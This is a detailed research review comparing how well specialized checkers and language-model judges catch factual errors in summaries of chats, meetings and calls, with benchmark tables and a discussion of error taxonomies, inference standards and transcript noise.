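Laban and colleagues also compared news with chats, using existing ratings and then a benchmark of their own. For the first comparison, they turned Gao and Wan's 1-to-5 ratings of SAMSum summaries into yes-or-no labels and ran 13 checkers on the summaries. Eleven scored lower on the chats than on the news collection. DAE fell from 76.0% to 56.2%, QAFactEval from 73.9% to 64.4% and GPT-4 from 73.6% to 68.4%.

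Some of that loss comes from converting the ratings to yes-or-no labels. GPT-4 passed 2% of the summaries with the lowest average ratings and 88% of those rated 5, so its judgments matched the students' on clear cases. It passed about half of the summaries rated around 3.5 or 4, which have no obvious label. Including such cases in a benchmark will lower any checker's score.

SummEdits was designed to avoid that problem. It covers ten kinds of text, with about 40 source texts for each and a summary of every source text. An annotator first confirmed that each summary was well written and consistent with its source. GPT-3.5 Turbo then produced many slightly edited versions, and the same annotator marked each as consistent, inconsistent or borderline. In one edited news summary, European Commission employees are "not required" to delete TikTok from their work devices, while in the original they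 are forced to.

The researchers dropped the borderline cases, about 6% of the total, and annotators agreed on the remaining 6,348 summaries with a kappa of 0.92. The procedure is the same for every kind of text, so the labels should be about equally reliable for news and conversation. Human accuracy supports this, at 90.0% on news, 89.4% on SAMSum chats and 90.7% on QMSum meetings.

The table gives balanced accuracy on news and four kinds of conversation. The sales calls are fictional transcripts written by ChatGPT, and the earnings calls are real calls in which companies discuss their results.

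| Checker | News | SAMSum chats | QMSum meetings | Sales calls | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 61.7 | 59.5 | 52.0 | 50.8 | 58.6 |
| SummaC | 62.1 | 54.7 | 56.6 | 59.0 | 64.4 |
| QAFactEval | 74.6 | 66.3 | 62.4 | 68.5 | 72.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.5 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 79.7 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 80.4 | 87.6 | 88.0 |
| People | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.8 | 95.4 |

The specialized checkers did worse on chats and meetings than on news. QAFactEval scored 8 points lower on chats than on news, and 12 points lower on meetings. Laban and colleagues write that all three specialized checkers did best on news, but in their results SummaC scored higher on earnings calls. GPT-4 scored 0.4 points lower on chats than on news and 3 points lower on meetings, but it scored higher on both kinds of call. Its lowest score was 71.1%, on US legislative bills.

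This is the best controlled of the comparisons, and it fits the domain-shift explanation well. The checkers built and tuned on news lost accuracy on other kinds of text, while a general language model lost almost none. People did equally well on news and chats, so the chats were not inherently harder, at least for this kind of error.

The errors were planted, though, rather than made by summarizers. Of the inconsistent summaries, 78% had an altered name or phrase, and many had several kinds of alteration. Checkers averaged 59.2% on summaries with one kind and 74.1% on those with four. Summaries that credit a promise to the wrong speaker because a pronoun was hard to follow are probably rarer here than in TofuEval. The edited summaries of each type also come from at most 40 texts, so a few unusual chats could noticeably change a score.

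GPT-4's near-equal scores come from 2023, and edits can be made harder to detect. On *SummExecEdit* (2024), another benchmark of edited summaries, the best detector was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 73% accuracy.

### UniSumEval

*UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) annotates errors that summarizers made on their own, using the same method for nine kinds of text. Four of the nine are conversations: daily-life dialogues from DialogSum, bookings with a service agent, MediaSum interviews and MeetingBank meetings. The news comes from CNN/DailyMail. The benchmark includes 25 texts of each kind, chosen because a language model had flagged an error in at least one of nine summarizers' summaries. People then labeled every sentence of all nine summaries of each text, or 225 summaries per kind of text.

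The table shows Pearson correlations between a checker's score for a summary and the share of the summary's sentences that people found correct. In the first GPT-4 Turbo row, the prompt asks for a rating of the whole summary, and in the second it asks for a rating of each sentence. The last row shows the annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Checker | News | Daily life | Bookings | Interviews | Meetings |
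|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| AlignScore | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| MiniCheck | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole summary | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, by sentence | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Agreement among annotators | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

GPT-4 Turbo did somewhat better on news than on most kinds of conversation. When it judged whole summaries, its correlation was 0.65 on news and averaged 0.60 across the four kinds of conversation. When it judged each sentence, the figures were 0.63 for news and 0.53 for conversations. The specialized checkers did poorly on both, though AlignScore did better on daily-life dialogues and meetings than on news. Among the conversations, GPT-4 Turbo's whole-summary correlation was lowest on interviews, where the annotators also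 agreed least.

The gap between GPT-4 Turbo and the specialized checkers is probably too large in these figures. To help annotators with long texts, Lee and colleagues showed them a language model's verdict and reasoning for each sentence. With this help, agreement among the annotators rose from 0.28 to 0.63. They rejected 19% of the errors the model flagged, but someone who reads a persuasive explanation first will probably agree with it more often than someone who starts from the text. This favors other language models over QAFactEval or AlignScore. Tang and colleagues' annotators worked without such help, and in their results the specialized checkers beat every language model except GPT-4.

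UniSumEval also compares the summarizers. In short texts, people judged 92.1% of summary sentences correct when the source was written prose and 91.0% when it was conversation. In long texts, they judged 93.1% and 88.0% correct. Nearly all the difference in short texts comes from the two older models, BART and Flan-T5. BART scored 87.6% on short prose and 81.5% on short conversations, and Flan-T5 scored 90.4% and 72.3%, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 97.3% and 99.0%. GPT-4 Turbo did worse on long conversations, with 92.6% against 98.1% on long prose. UniSumEval uses texts chosen because they had caused errors, so error rates on ordinary texts should be lower.

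Some of the apparent effect of conversation comes from length. The interviews and meetings in UniSumEval are long, while the CNN/DailyMail articles are short. It is fairer to compare the conversations with the long written texts (government reports, medical papers and science fiction stories). GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of whole summaries had correlations with people's judgments of 0.41 on the reports, −0.14 on the medical papers and 0.41 on the stories, all lower than the 0.48 on interviews and 0.60 on meetings.

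## Language models as judges of who said what, in what order and in what sense

On the shared benchmarks, the better language models checked dialogue summaries about as well as news summaries. But those scores combine every kind of error, so a model could do well overall and still confuse the speakers or miss a change of plan. Three studies since 2023 have looked at such mistakes separately. The error rates they report differ widely, partly because they use different standards for how much a summary may infer from what people said.

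### Questions made from summarizers' mistakes

Checking a summary of a chat requires understanding the chat. In *Exploring the Factual Consistency in Dialogue Comprehension of Large Language Models*, She, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested this understanding by having five language models, including ChatGPT and the open models Alpaca and Vicuna, summarize the 150 SAMSum chats that Wang and colleagues had studied. Annotators marked the errors and corrected each faulty summary with as few changes as possible.

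On average, 26.8% of the summaries contained an error. The rate was 40% for Alpaca, 16% for ChatGPT and 11.3% for GPT-4, which the researchers added later. The human-written reference summaries had an error rate of 9.3%, counting the same five error types. Wang and colleagues' figure for those summaries is higher, at 17%, probably because they used a sixth type for other errors. By the five-type count, GPT-4 was nearly as reliable in 2023 as the people who wrote SAMSum's summaries.

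The annotators then wrote questions whose answers would differ between the faulty and corrected summaries. In one chat, Maya asks Boris to bring in the clothes hanging outside, but he isn't home and says he will tell Brian to do it. When asked whether Brian or Boris will bring home the clothes, ChatGPT chose Boris.

Adding the errors Wang and colleagues had found gave 1,484 questions about 446 faulty summaries. Each question has two options, so guessing would be wrong half the time. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for each kind of summary error. A question can count under several kinds.

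| Model | Subject or object | Pronoun | Invented event | Time or place | Negation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 51.6 | 47.5 | 58.0 | 47.7 | 46.6 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 41.6 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.4 | 32.8 | 40.5 |
| ChatGPT | 25.2 | 24.6 | 29.8 | 28.1 | 31.4 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 24.2 | 20.1 | 22.2 | 18.5 |
| Average of eight models | 36.6 | 34.4 | 40.4 | 37.8 | 35.7 | 36.1 |

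She et al. conclude that understanding subjects and objects is still challenging for language models. Wrong subjects and objects were the most frequent errors in the summaries, and 709 of the questions concern one. But the models did no worse on those questions than on the rest. GPT-4 got 15.2% of them wrong, compared with 24.2% of the questions about invented events and 22.2% of those about negation. Summaries of chats are mostly about who does what, so a model has many chances to name the wrong person, even if it rarely goes wrong on any one of them.

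The error rates are high by design, because every question covers something that at least one summarizer misread. On DREAM, an older set of dialogue questions taken from listening tests, GPT-4 got only 3.3% wrong. She et al. tried to reduce the errors by training three open models on 40,000 automatically generated exercises, such as filling in the missing person in a summary. The average error rate on their questions fell from about 45% to 40%.

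### Plausible conclusions that nobody stated

In a SAMSum chat, Greg tells Betsy that he has to stay late at work. She asks, "What about Johnny?", and it turns out that neither of them can pick him up from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is probably right, although nobody in the chat says whose child he is.

Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, call this a circumstantial inference, meaning a conclusion that the conversation suggests but doesn't directly support. They explain it with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Greg has no reason to tell Betsy who Johnny is, but a journalist would have to tell readers. Ramprasad and colleagues renamed the category "contextual inference" in the conference version.

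In one study, GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B summarized chats from SAMSum and DialogSum that earlier studies had used, so their summaries could be compared with those of BART and other models trained on dialogue summaries. Two freelance fact-checkers marked the unsupported phrases, and one of the researchers, a linguist, sorted them by type. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the language models' errors and 1% of BART's.

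About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error. That was better than the older models but far worse than the rate of under 5% that an earlier study found for GPT-3's news summaries. The gap suggests that conversation is harder to summarize, but the two studies had different annotators, who may have applied different standards. If each faulty summary had one error and circumstantial inferences made up the usual share of GPT-4's errors, ignoring them would lower its rate from 23% to about 14%, close to the 11.3% that She and colleagues found.

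The language models also made different reference errors from BART. In BART summaries, 95% of these errors were confused pronouns or nouns, and only 5% credited words or acts to the wrong person. In the language models' summaries, 58% were misattributions. In one example, Person2 says "Please call me or send e-mail", but the summary has Person1 saying that Person2 could call or email.

Ramprasad and colleagues then tested whether checkers could find these errors. The table shows balanced accuracy on whole summaries, in percent.

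| Checker | Summaries by fine-tuned models | Summaries by language models |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| QAFactEval | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| SummaC, simple version | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| SummaC, trained version | 51.2 | 46.9 |
| ChatGPT, one yes-or-no question | 73.0 | 60.3 |
| ChatGPT, a prompt for each error type, with examples | 75.6 | 70.3 |

QAFactEval's 39.8% is worse than guessing, which is odd because it scored well above chance on other summaries of chats. The paper describes treating scores above the cut-off as non-factual, but QAFactEval and SummaC give higher scores to better-supported summaries. If the researchers applied the rule as written, they reversed the verdicts, so the figures for these checkers are doubtful.

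ChatGPT lost 13 points on summaries by language models when it answered a single question about each one. Using a separate prompt for each error type, then a second prompt to confirm each suspected phrase, recovered most of the loss. ChatGPT still found only 31% of the phrases that the fact-checkers had marked, and 36% of its flags were correct. Its F1 score was 33%, compared with 67% between the two fact-checkers, so even a careful human would fall well short of a perfect score.

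### The ten error types of DIAL-SUMMER

In February 2026, Ramnath and colleagues published the most detailed list of error types for dialogue summaries. Five of the ten types concern speakers and turns, and the other five concern what a speaker said within a turn. The paper illustrates all ten with one short conversation. A person asks an AI assistant for a steak and mushroom recipe. The assistant says it will look, then reports one with roasted beets and potato salad. The person calls it yummy, and the assistant asks whether they are in the mood for a homemade version.

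| Error type | Level | What a faulty summary does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | Turns | puts the assistant's last question before the person's "yummy" |
| Missed turn | Turns | leaves out the last question |
| Speaker misattribution | Turns | has the assistant call the recipe yummy |
| Speaker identity bias | Turns | calls the person "she" |
| Viewpoint distortion | Turns | reports as fact that the assistant began looking for a recipe |
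| Wrong linking | Within a turn | turns the side dishes into roasted potato and beet salad |
| Changed meaning | Within a turn | replaces mushroom with tofu |
| Extrinsic conversation | Within a turn | adds a request for greens on the side |
| Extrinsic context | Within a turn | adds that the person was probably hungry |
| Missed conversation | Within a turn | leaves out the potato salad |

The two "missed" types measure completeness, and Ramnath and colleagues count viewpoint distortion separately because they consider it subjective. They call the other seven types hallucinations. The broadest of these, changed meaning, covers exaggeration, questions reported as statements, and misread idioms, as well as plain substitutions like the tofu.

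For their dataset, the researchers had the open model Llama 3.3 70B summarize 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each with at least four turns. In-house annotators, two for each error type, checked every summary for that type, and the researchers settled ties. They found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries.

This rate is about three times what Ramprasad and colleagues found for GPT-4. The summarizers differ, and so does the strictness of the labels. "Probably because they were hungry" counts as an error here even though the summary marks it as a guess. The summaries were also longer than SAMSum's, averaging more than four sentences, so each had more chances to contain a mistake.

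Hallucinations within a turn occurred in 62% of summaries, and most of these could also occur in a summary of a news article. Only 24% of summaries had a hallucination involving speakers or turns, the kind specific to dialogue. Viewpoint distortion occurred in 20.8%. Speaker identity bias never occurred, probably because the speakers are called "Human" and "Assistant", although Ramnath and colleagues saw it in a preliminary look at SAMSum.

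Viewpoint distortion was most common at the start of a summary, where the summarizer reported a speaker's stated reason for asking as fact. Invented material came mostly at the end, often as a comment on what a speaker had meant. One summary ends with the words "implying a misunderstanding in how the playlists were to be shared", though neither speaker had mentioned a misunderstanding.

### How well four judges found these errors

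Ramnath and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models as judges. Each judge received the conversation, the summary, a definition of one error type and some worked examples. It then labeled every sentence of the summary or, for missed turns, every turn of the conversation. The researchers ran each case five times and combined the answers. They counted a summary as faulty if the judge flagged any part of it. The table shows balanced accuracy on whole summaries, in percent.

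| Error type | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | 78.4 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Missed turn | 82.9 | 60.3 | 64.3 | 54.8 |
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 58.7 |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 57.4 |
| Wrong linking | 68.8 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Changed meaning | 55.0 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 47.8 |
| Extrinsic conversation | 62.8 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 |
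| Extrinsic context | 72.9 | 73.2 | 63.6 | 63.5 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly good at detecting swapped speakers and turns in the wrong order, but they did little better than chance at detecting changed meaning. If an error type appears in 40 of the 192 summaries, the 95% interval extends about 9 points on either side of such a score. Both models are therefore probably better at detecting swapped speakers than changed meaning, but the differences between the two models are mostly too small to interpret.

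This fits She and colleagues' results, in which GPT-4 handled questions about people better than questions about negation or invented events, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if the main difficulty with conversation were keeping track of who is talking. However, speakers are unusually easy to follow in these conversations. There are only two of them, they take strict turns, and a request for a recipe almost certainly comes from the user. The judges might do much worse on a meeting where any of six people could have made the same proposal.

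The low scores on changed meaning may also reflect the labels. Ramnath and colleagues call their annotation of this type moderately harsh and suspect that the judges tolerate more change than the annotators do. They didn't examine the judges' reasoning, and balanced accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge missed errors or raised false alarms. A judge that accepted every paraphrase would score 50%, close to Claude's 51.6%.

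On viewpoint distortion, Claude scored 56.8% on whole summaries but 76.1% on single sentences. The most likely explanation is that it caught most of the distorted sentences but also flagged some correct ones. When summaries have four or more sentences, a few false alarms are enough to make almost every summary look faulty.

A second experiment tested whether the new list of errors helps a judge that only has to find hallucinations in general. The judges received either a basic definition (the sentence contradicts the conversation or adds to it) or a detailed error list from TofuEval, DIAL-SUMMER or *FineSurE*, a 2024 summary-evaluation method. Each cell gives balanced accuracy on whole summaries, then on single sentences.

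| Error list in the prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic definition | 66.1 / 58.6 | 65.4 / 58.4 | 64.4 / 60.4 | 60.1 / 56.3 |
| TofuEval | 62.9 / 59.8 | 64.8 / 59.6 | 63.8 / 61.9 | 61.3 / 55.4 |
| *FineSurE* | 67.2 / 59.9 | 66.5 / 59.7 | 57.4 / 61.8 | 60.9 / 55.3 |
| DIAL-SUMMER | 67.2 / 60.6 | 68.4 / 62.5 | 61.0 / 63.3 | 63.3 / 56.5 |

Compared with the basic definition, the DIAL-SUMMER list raised whole-summary scores by 1 point for GPT-5 and 3 points for Claude and Qwen, but lowered Llama's by 3. On single sentences, all four models gained between 0.2 and 4 points. Ramnath and colleagues take this as evidence for their list, but the gains are small. Only about 57 of the summaries have no hallucination, so a changed verdict on one of them moves balanced accuracy by 0.9 points, and three or four such changes could account for Claude's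 gain. The list also had an advantage because the annotators had used the same definitions to produce the labels.

DIAL-SUMMER has no news summaries, but *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) labeled 2,044 sentences from summaries of written passages, including news reports. GPT-5 reached 82.5% balanced accuracy on them, compared with about 60% on DIAL-SUMMER's sentences. This large gap may not be due only to the difference between writing and conversation, because Ding and colleagues left out the sentences they considered unclear, about a tenth of the total, while Ramnath and colleagues kept every sentence and applied a strict rule to it.

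### Where inference ends and error begins

Ramprasad and colleagues concede that "their son" is an error by the traditional definition, but argue that such inferences can be reasonable in open-ended conversation and useful when the dialogue is ambiguous. In their view, whether an inference is acceptable depends on the harm it could do if wrong. Inferring from talk about blood sugar that a patient has diabetes could do harm, while a wrong guess about a family relationship usually won't.

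The argument for a strict rule is that readers can't tell which statements in a summary came from the speakers and which the model inferred. In another of Ramprasad and colleagues' examples, Peyton has been asking Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron answers, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton a daughter, but the evidence is thin, because when Greg calls Betsy "honey", the word suggests a wife.

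A strict rule can also conflict with what other annotators require. In a chat about a trip to Madagascar, Marsha says "we've planned the trip with John last night". According to She and colleagues, a summary that leaves John off the list of travelers is wrong, and the correct answer to their question about how many people are going is five. But in the lines they print, Marsha could mean only that John helped with the planning. A judge that did not infer that John was going would get the question wrong, while Ramprasad and colleagues' fact-checkers might have marked that inference as unsupported.

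Recent work on conversations uses both strict and lenient standards for inference. In *Beyond Transcripts* (2026), the judge's prompt allows only statements that the transcript entails. The prompt in *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) accepts "reasonable inference" that follows naturally from the transcript and includes an instruction not to penalize a sentence for combining several turns. An inferred detail such as "their son" should lose points under the first prompt and would probably pass under the second, so scores from the two aren't comparable.

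There is similar disagreement about speakers. In *OSynth* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated faithfulness with instructions to ignore who said what, which a separate measure covers. A summary that swapped Lilly's offer and Marshall's refusal could get full marks for faithfulness under that rule. The annotation guidelines in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) instead require the transcript to support the attribution as well as the content.

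Ding and colleagues propose a middle category for statements that follow from the source only when a reader adds outside knowledge. In one example, the article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters. Readers who know golf would accept this, but others couldn't confirm it from the article. About 9% of the sentences fell into this category, and judges mostly rated them faithful.

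Outside sources would settle some disputes about conversations. When a speaker plans to vote for "Biden" and the summary has "Joe Biden", anyone can look up the first name. But nobody can look up whose son Johnny is, so under Ding and colleagues' definitions, "their son" would have to be labelled fabricated, just like a wholly invented event.

Ding and colleagues treat a quotation with a clear source as reliable, so a summary may state its content as fact. This is the reverse of Ramnath and colleagues' rule on viewpoint distortion. Applied to an interview, it would let a summary present a guest's opinion of the airlines as fact, which Tang and colleagues count as an error. Ding and colleagues took their convention from how people read academic papers, where the claims in a cited source have usually had some checking. It suits conversation less well.

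People can agree on a standard when the guidelines are clear and the units are small. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, two annotators judged whether transcripts supported 213 individual facts from meeting minutes, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.80 (interval 0.71 to 0.87). A language model agreed with one of them with a kappa of 0.62 (0.52 to 0.72). The intervals barely overlap, so the model's disagreement with people probably isn't due only to unclear cases.

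### Newer judges and longer checklists

Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released in 2025. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested one of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 146 summaries of chats and meetings from SummEdits, the benchmark of edited summaries. Half of the summaries were consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a checklist of ten yes-or-no questions, and a summary had to pass every question in use. The balanced accuracies in the last column are calculated from the two published rates.

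| Instructions to the judge | Consistent summaries passed (%) | Inconsistent summaries caught (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict, no checklist | 91.1 | 76.0 | 83.6 |
| First 3 checks | 86.3 | 77.4 | 81.9 |
| First 6 checks | 79.5 | 80.8 | 80.2 |
| All 10 checks | 76.7 | 83.6 | 80.2 |

Longer checklists made the judge stricter but not more accurate. The judge's best result is about the same as GPT-4's 2023 result on SummEdits chats and meetings, although a sample of 146 gives a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way.

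The annotators' standard fell between strict and lenient. In one chat, Ann asks Mike to buy butter. They accepted a summary in which she asks him to "acquire" it, but rejected one in which she asks for unsalted butter. After reading 46 labeled examples, Opus 5.5 concluded that the annotators allowed brief interpretations, such as saying what a set of ratings suggests, but not a claim that several people had agreed on something only one of them had said. It rewrote the checklist to match. On 100 other summaries, the new version passed 40 of the 51 consistent ones, up from 37, and caught 40 of the 49 inconsistent ones, up from 39.

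Asgari and colleagues then had Opus 5.5 review this checklist without labels. The model added questions that look well suited to conversation, such as whether the summary gives the final version of a plan that changed and whether it treats jokes as jokes. The number of consistent summaries that passed fell from 40 to 28. The same revision removed some of the allowances for interpretation, so the new questions may not have caused the drop.

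Strict checklists rejected an even larger share of faithful summaries outside conversation. Asgari and colleagues repeated the test on RAGTruth, a collection of language models' answers and news summaries in which people have marked the unsupported passages. Ten general checks passed only 48.8% of the faithful news summaries, compared with 76.7% of the consistent summaries of conversations. Without a checklist, Sonnet 5.5's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on RAGTruth's answers and news summaries together, less than a point above its score on conversations. However, language models made the errors in RAGTruth on their own, while those in SummEdits were planted.

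## Long and recorded conversations

Most of the conversations in the tests so far are short, and the checkers are given typed chats or carefully prepared transcripts. A real meeting can run to many thousands of words, and its transcript often contains speech recognition errors. Government reports can be as long as meetings, and speech recognizers also make mistakes on news broadcasts, so neither difficulty is unique to conversation.

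### When the conversation does not fit

Many entailment checkers accept at most 512 tokens, or about 400 words, for the source and summary together. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, ran into this limit when they used an entailment model called HHEM to check summaries of customer-support transcripts at the travel company Expedia. At least some of the transcripts were chats with a virtual agent. In one of their datasets, the transcripts average 746 tokens and the summaries 50. The summary comes after the transcript in the input, and the software cuts overlong inputs from the end. It therefore removes the summary first, and the model may score an input with no summary in it.

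Jing and colleagues split the transcript into pieces, scored the whole summary against each piece, and kept the highest score. Each piece repeated the last 32 tokens (about 25 words) of the one before. In a 512-token input, a 50-token summary and three marker tokens leave room for 459 tokens of transcript, so an average transcript takes two pieces. An hour-long meeting with 16,000 words would take about 48.

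In an invented meeting, Priya asks whether to move the launch to June. Tom replies that Dana asked for the move last week, because her team is still waiting for the test results and can't start training the sales staff without them. Priya says "Then let's do it", and Tom says "I'll tell her today." Suppose the first piece of the transcript ends after Tom's long reply.

| Summary sentence | True? | First piece | Second piece |
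|---|---|---|---|
| Priya agreed to move the launch to June | Yes | Has the proposal but no decision | Has a decision but not what it is about |
| Tom will tell Dana today | Yes | Names Dana but has no promise | Has the promise but doesn't name Dana |
| Tom will tell Priya today | No | Has no promise | Has the promise, and Priya is the only woman named |

Neither piece supports the two true sentences, while the second seems to support the false one. Repeating 25 words would bring Dana's name into the second piece, but not Priya's question about June. A cut in a news article can also separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, but it seldom separates a question from its answer, so this part of the problem comes from conversation.

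Splitting has a second cost, which grows with length. Suppose each piece has a probability $p$ of seeming to support a given false statement, independently of the others. If the checker keeps the best score from $n$ pieces, the probability that it accepts the statement is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 2%, this is 4% for two pieces and 62% for 48. Real pieces are not independent, but Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in *SAUCE*. They tested DeBERTa-v3, a newer entailment model, on Zhang and Chai's hypotheses about telephone conversations. In one run, the model received only the passage annotators had selected for each hypothesis. In the other, it scored the whole conversation in blocks of five lines and kept the best match. The table shows the results in percent for two cut-offs, with balanced accuracy calculated from the other two rows.

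| | Selected passage, cut-off 0.9 | Whole conversation, cut-off 0.9 | Selected passage, cut-off 0.98 | Whole conversation, cut-off 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses accepted | 88.4 | 92.2 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| False hypotheses rejected | 63.6 | 39.7 | 77.1 | 61.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 76.0 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 73.2 |

With the whole conversation and the lower cut-off, the model accepted three out of five false hypotheses. Some of these acceptances may not be mistakes, because a hypothesis that does not follow from the selected passage may follow from another part of the call. Still, a long news report would give a checker just as many chances to find a false match.

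Many of the remaining mistakes come from features of conversation. Sung and colleagues found that most wrongly accepted hypotheses had the wrong tense or the wrong speaker. For example, the model took speaker A's remark "He, he plays on MURPHY BROWN" (an American television series) as support for the claim that A plays on the show.

### How short the test conversations are

The benchmarks contain few conversations long enough to cause these problems. The chats in Gao and Wan's data average 130 words. Tang and colleagues chose transcripts of 800 to 1,200 words for TofuEval so that they would fit the input of every model tested and still be long enough to cause errors. They add that longer transcripts might be hard to evaluate by hand. In the office meetings of one 2025 study, people speak about 1,600 words in six minutes, so a TofuEval transcript would cover three to four and a half minutes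 of such a meeting.

QMSum's meetings average 557 turns, but Zhu and colleagues used only questions whose relevant text fit within 700 tokens. This limit probably removed the harder half of the questions on specific topics, since a short passage is less likely to include a changed decision or a disagreement among several people.

Other fields also have datasets with shorter conversations than occur in practice. *Dialogue Inspectional Summarization with Factual Inconsistency Awareness* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a court hearing of one or two hours can contain 10,000 to 30,000 words, but the hearings in its dataset average 724 tokens. *Beyond Transcripts* cuts its longer telephone calls to five minutes.

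Summaries of long conversations are harder to check partly because of the work involved. Sung and colleagues had 12 people rank summaries of ten-minute calls by accuracy and informativeness. The participants found it exceptionally demanding to compare long transcripts with summaries, and they agreed on only 60% of the rankings.

### What longer inputs have changed

Current language models can read the transcript of an hour-long meeting without cutting it, but they may still overlook parts of it. In *CREAM*, Gong, Ai and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI models to list the key facts in a meeting and varied the maximum number allowed. GPT-4 Turbo listed 12 or 13 facts on average, whether the maximum was 16 or 100. GPT-4o listed 27 when the maximum was 30 but only 22 when it was 100.

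This matters most for judging whether a summary is complete. GPT-4o found 98.9% of the key facts in its own summaries when it had taken those facts from the transcript, but only 77.9% when they came from human-written summaries. The model may have skipped the same passages when summarizing and when judging, although people can also disagree with a model about which facts are important.

The prompt accounts for some of this. In 2026, Sung and colleagues reported that GPT-4o often lists more than 100 facts from a ten-minute recording when asked for all of them. Khairy and colleagues' evaluator, based on GPT-5.2, caught most of the errors planted in answers about meetings. Checkers can now take longer inputs, but researchers still have few summaries of whole meetings in which people have marked the naturally occurring errors.

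Checkers that compare a summary with a human-written one don't read the meeting, so they avoid problems with the input, but they can miss errors. *What's under the hood* (2024) compared these automatic measures with errors that experts had marked in meeting summaries. No measure correlated well with every type of error, and the measures often missed some types, including invented content and wrong references. A summary with one wrong name can still share nearly all its words with the human-written one.

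### Whether the source is the transcript or the conversation

A checker that relies on a transcript can't catch mistakes the summary has copied from it. Those mistakes can come from the speech recognizer, which turns sound into words, or the diarization system, which labels who said them.

In *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness*, Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues (2026) simulated both kinds of damage on careful transcripts of French political debates. They removed the speaker labels, capitals and punctuation, added filler words, replaced some words with similar-sounding ones, and scrambled the order of some passages. This made the text resemble the output of their company's speech recognizer.

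In one excerpt, the moderator asks Nicolas Sarkozy for his solutions, and François Hollande interrupts to say that he will raise the back-to-school allowance by 25%. The damaged version of the transcript has no speaker labels, so Hollande's promise comes directly after Sarkozy's name. A summary saying that Sarkozy promised the increase would match that transcript but misreport the debate.

By the usual definition, a summary that repeats a transcription error is consistent, just as a summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is. But a reader of a news summary wants to know what the article says, while a reader of a meeting summary wants to know what happened in the conversation, and the transcript is only a copy of that. The conversation should therefore be the standard for a product that summarizes meetings, and people should label the test summaries against the recording or a corrected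 transcript.

Scoring a checker by that standard would be unfair if it receives only the machine transcript. Suppose 15 of 100 summary sentences misreport the conversation, and five of those 15 copy a mistake from the transcript. A checker that compares summary and transcript perfectly will catch ten of the 15 and pass all 85 correct sentences, for a balanced accuracy of 83%. If the summarizer uses context to correct a misheard word, the checker could also lose points by flagging the corrected sentence as unsupported. A fair test either gives the checker the corrected transcript or reports the transcript's errors separately.

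Gong and colleagues compared GPT-4o's factuality judgments with human ones on FRANK's news summaries and on 139 examples from internal Zoom meetings at JPMorgan Chase. The Pearson correlation was 0.38 on news and 0.11 on meetings. If each meeting example is one summary, the 95% interval for the meeting correlation is −0.06 to 0.27, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the few errors that people reported in the meeting summaries came mostly from speech recognition, and GPT-4o could not have found those by comparing the summary with the transcript. It also raised many false alarms about unsupported content. In addition, FRANK's summaries came from older models that made many more mistakes. The gap therefore reflects transcript noise and the rarity of errors as well as any difficulty with conversation.

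Unreliable human judgment is a less likely explanation. In *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024), raters reached an alpha of 0.820 on whether a meeting summary contained hallucinations, though on different data.

### Finding transcription errors without the recording

Speech recognition errors are hard to find from the transcript alone. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tested whether language models can spot text invented by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. With the correct transcript for comparison and a prompt describing what Whisper typically invents, the best setup reached an F1 score of 58.7%. Without the correct transcript, F1 fell to 32.8%. The models tested were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so stronger ones may do better, but an invented phrase that fits the context is hard for any reader to spot.

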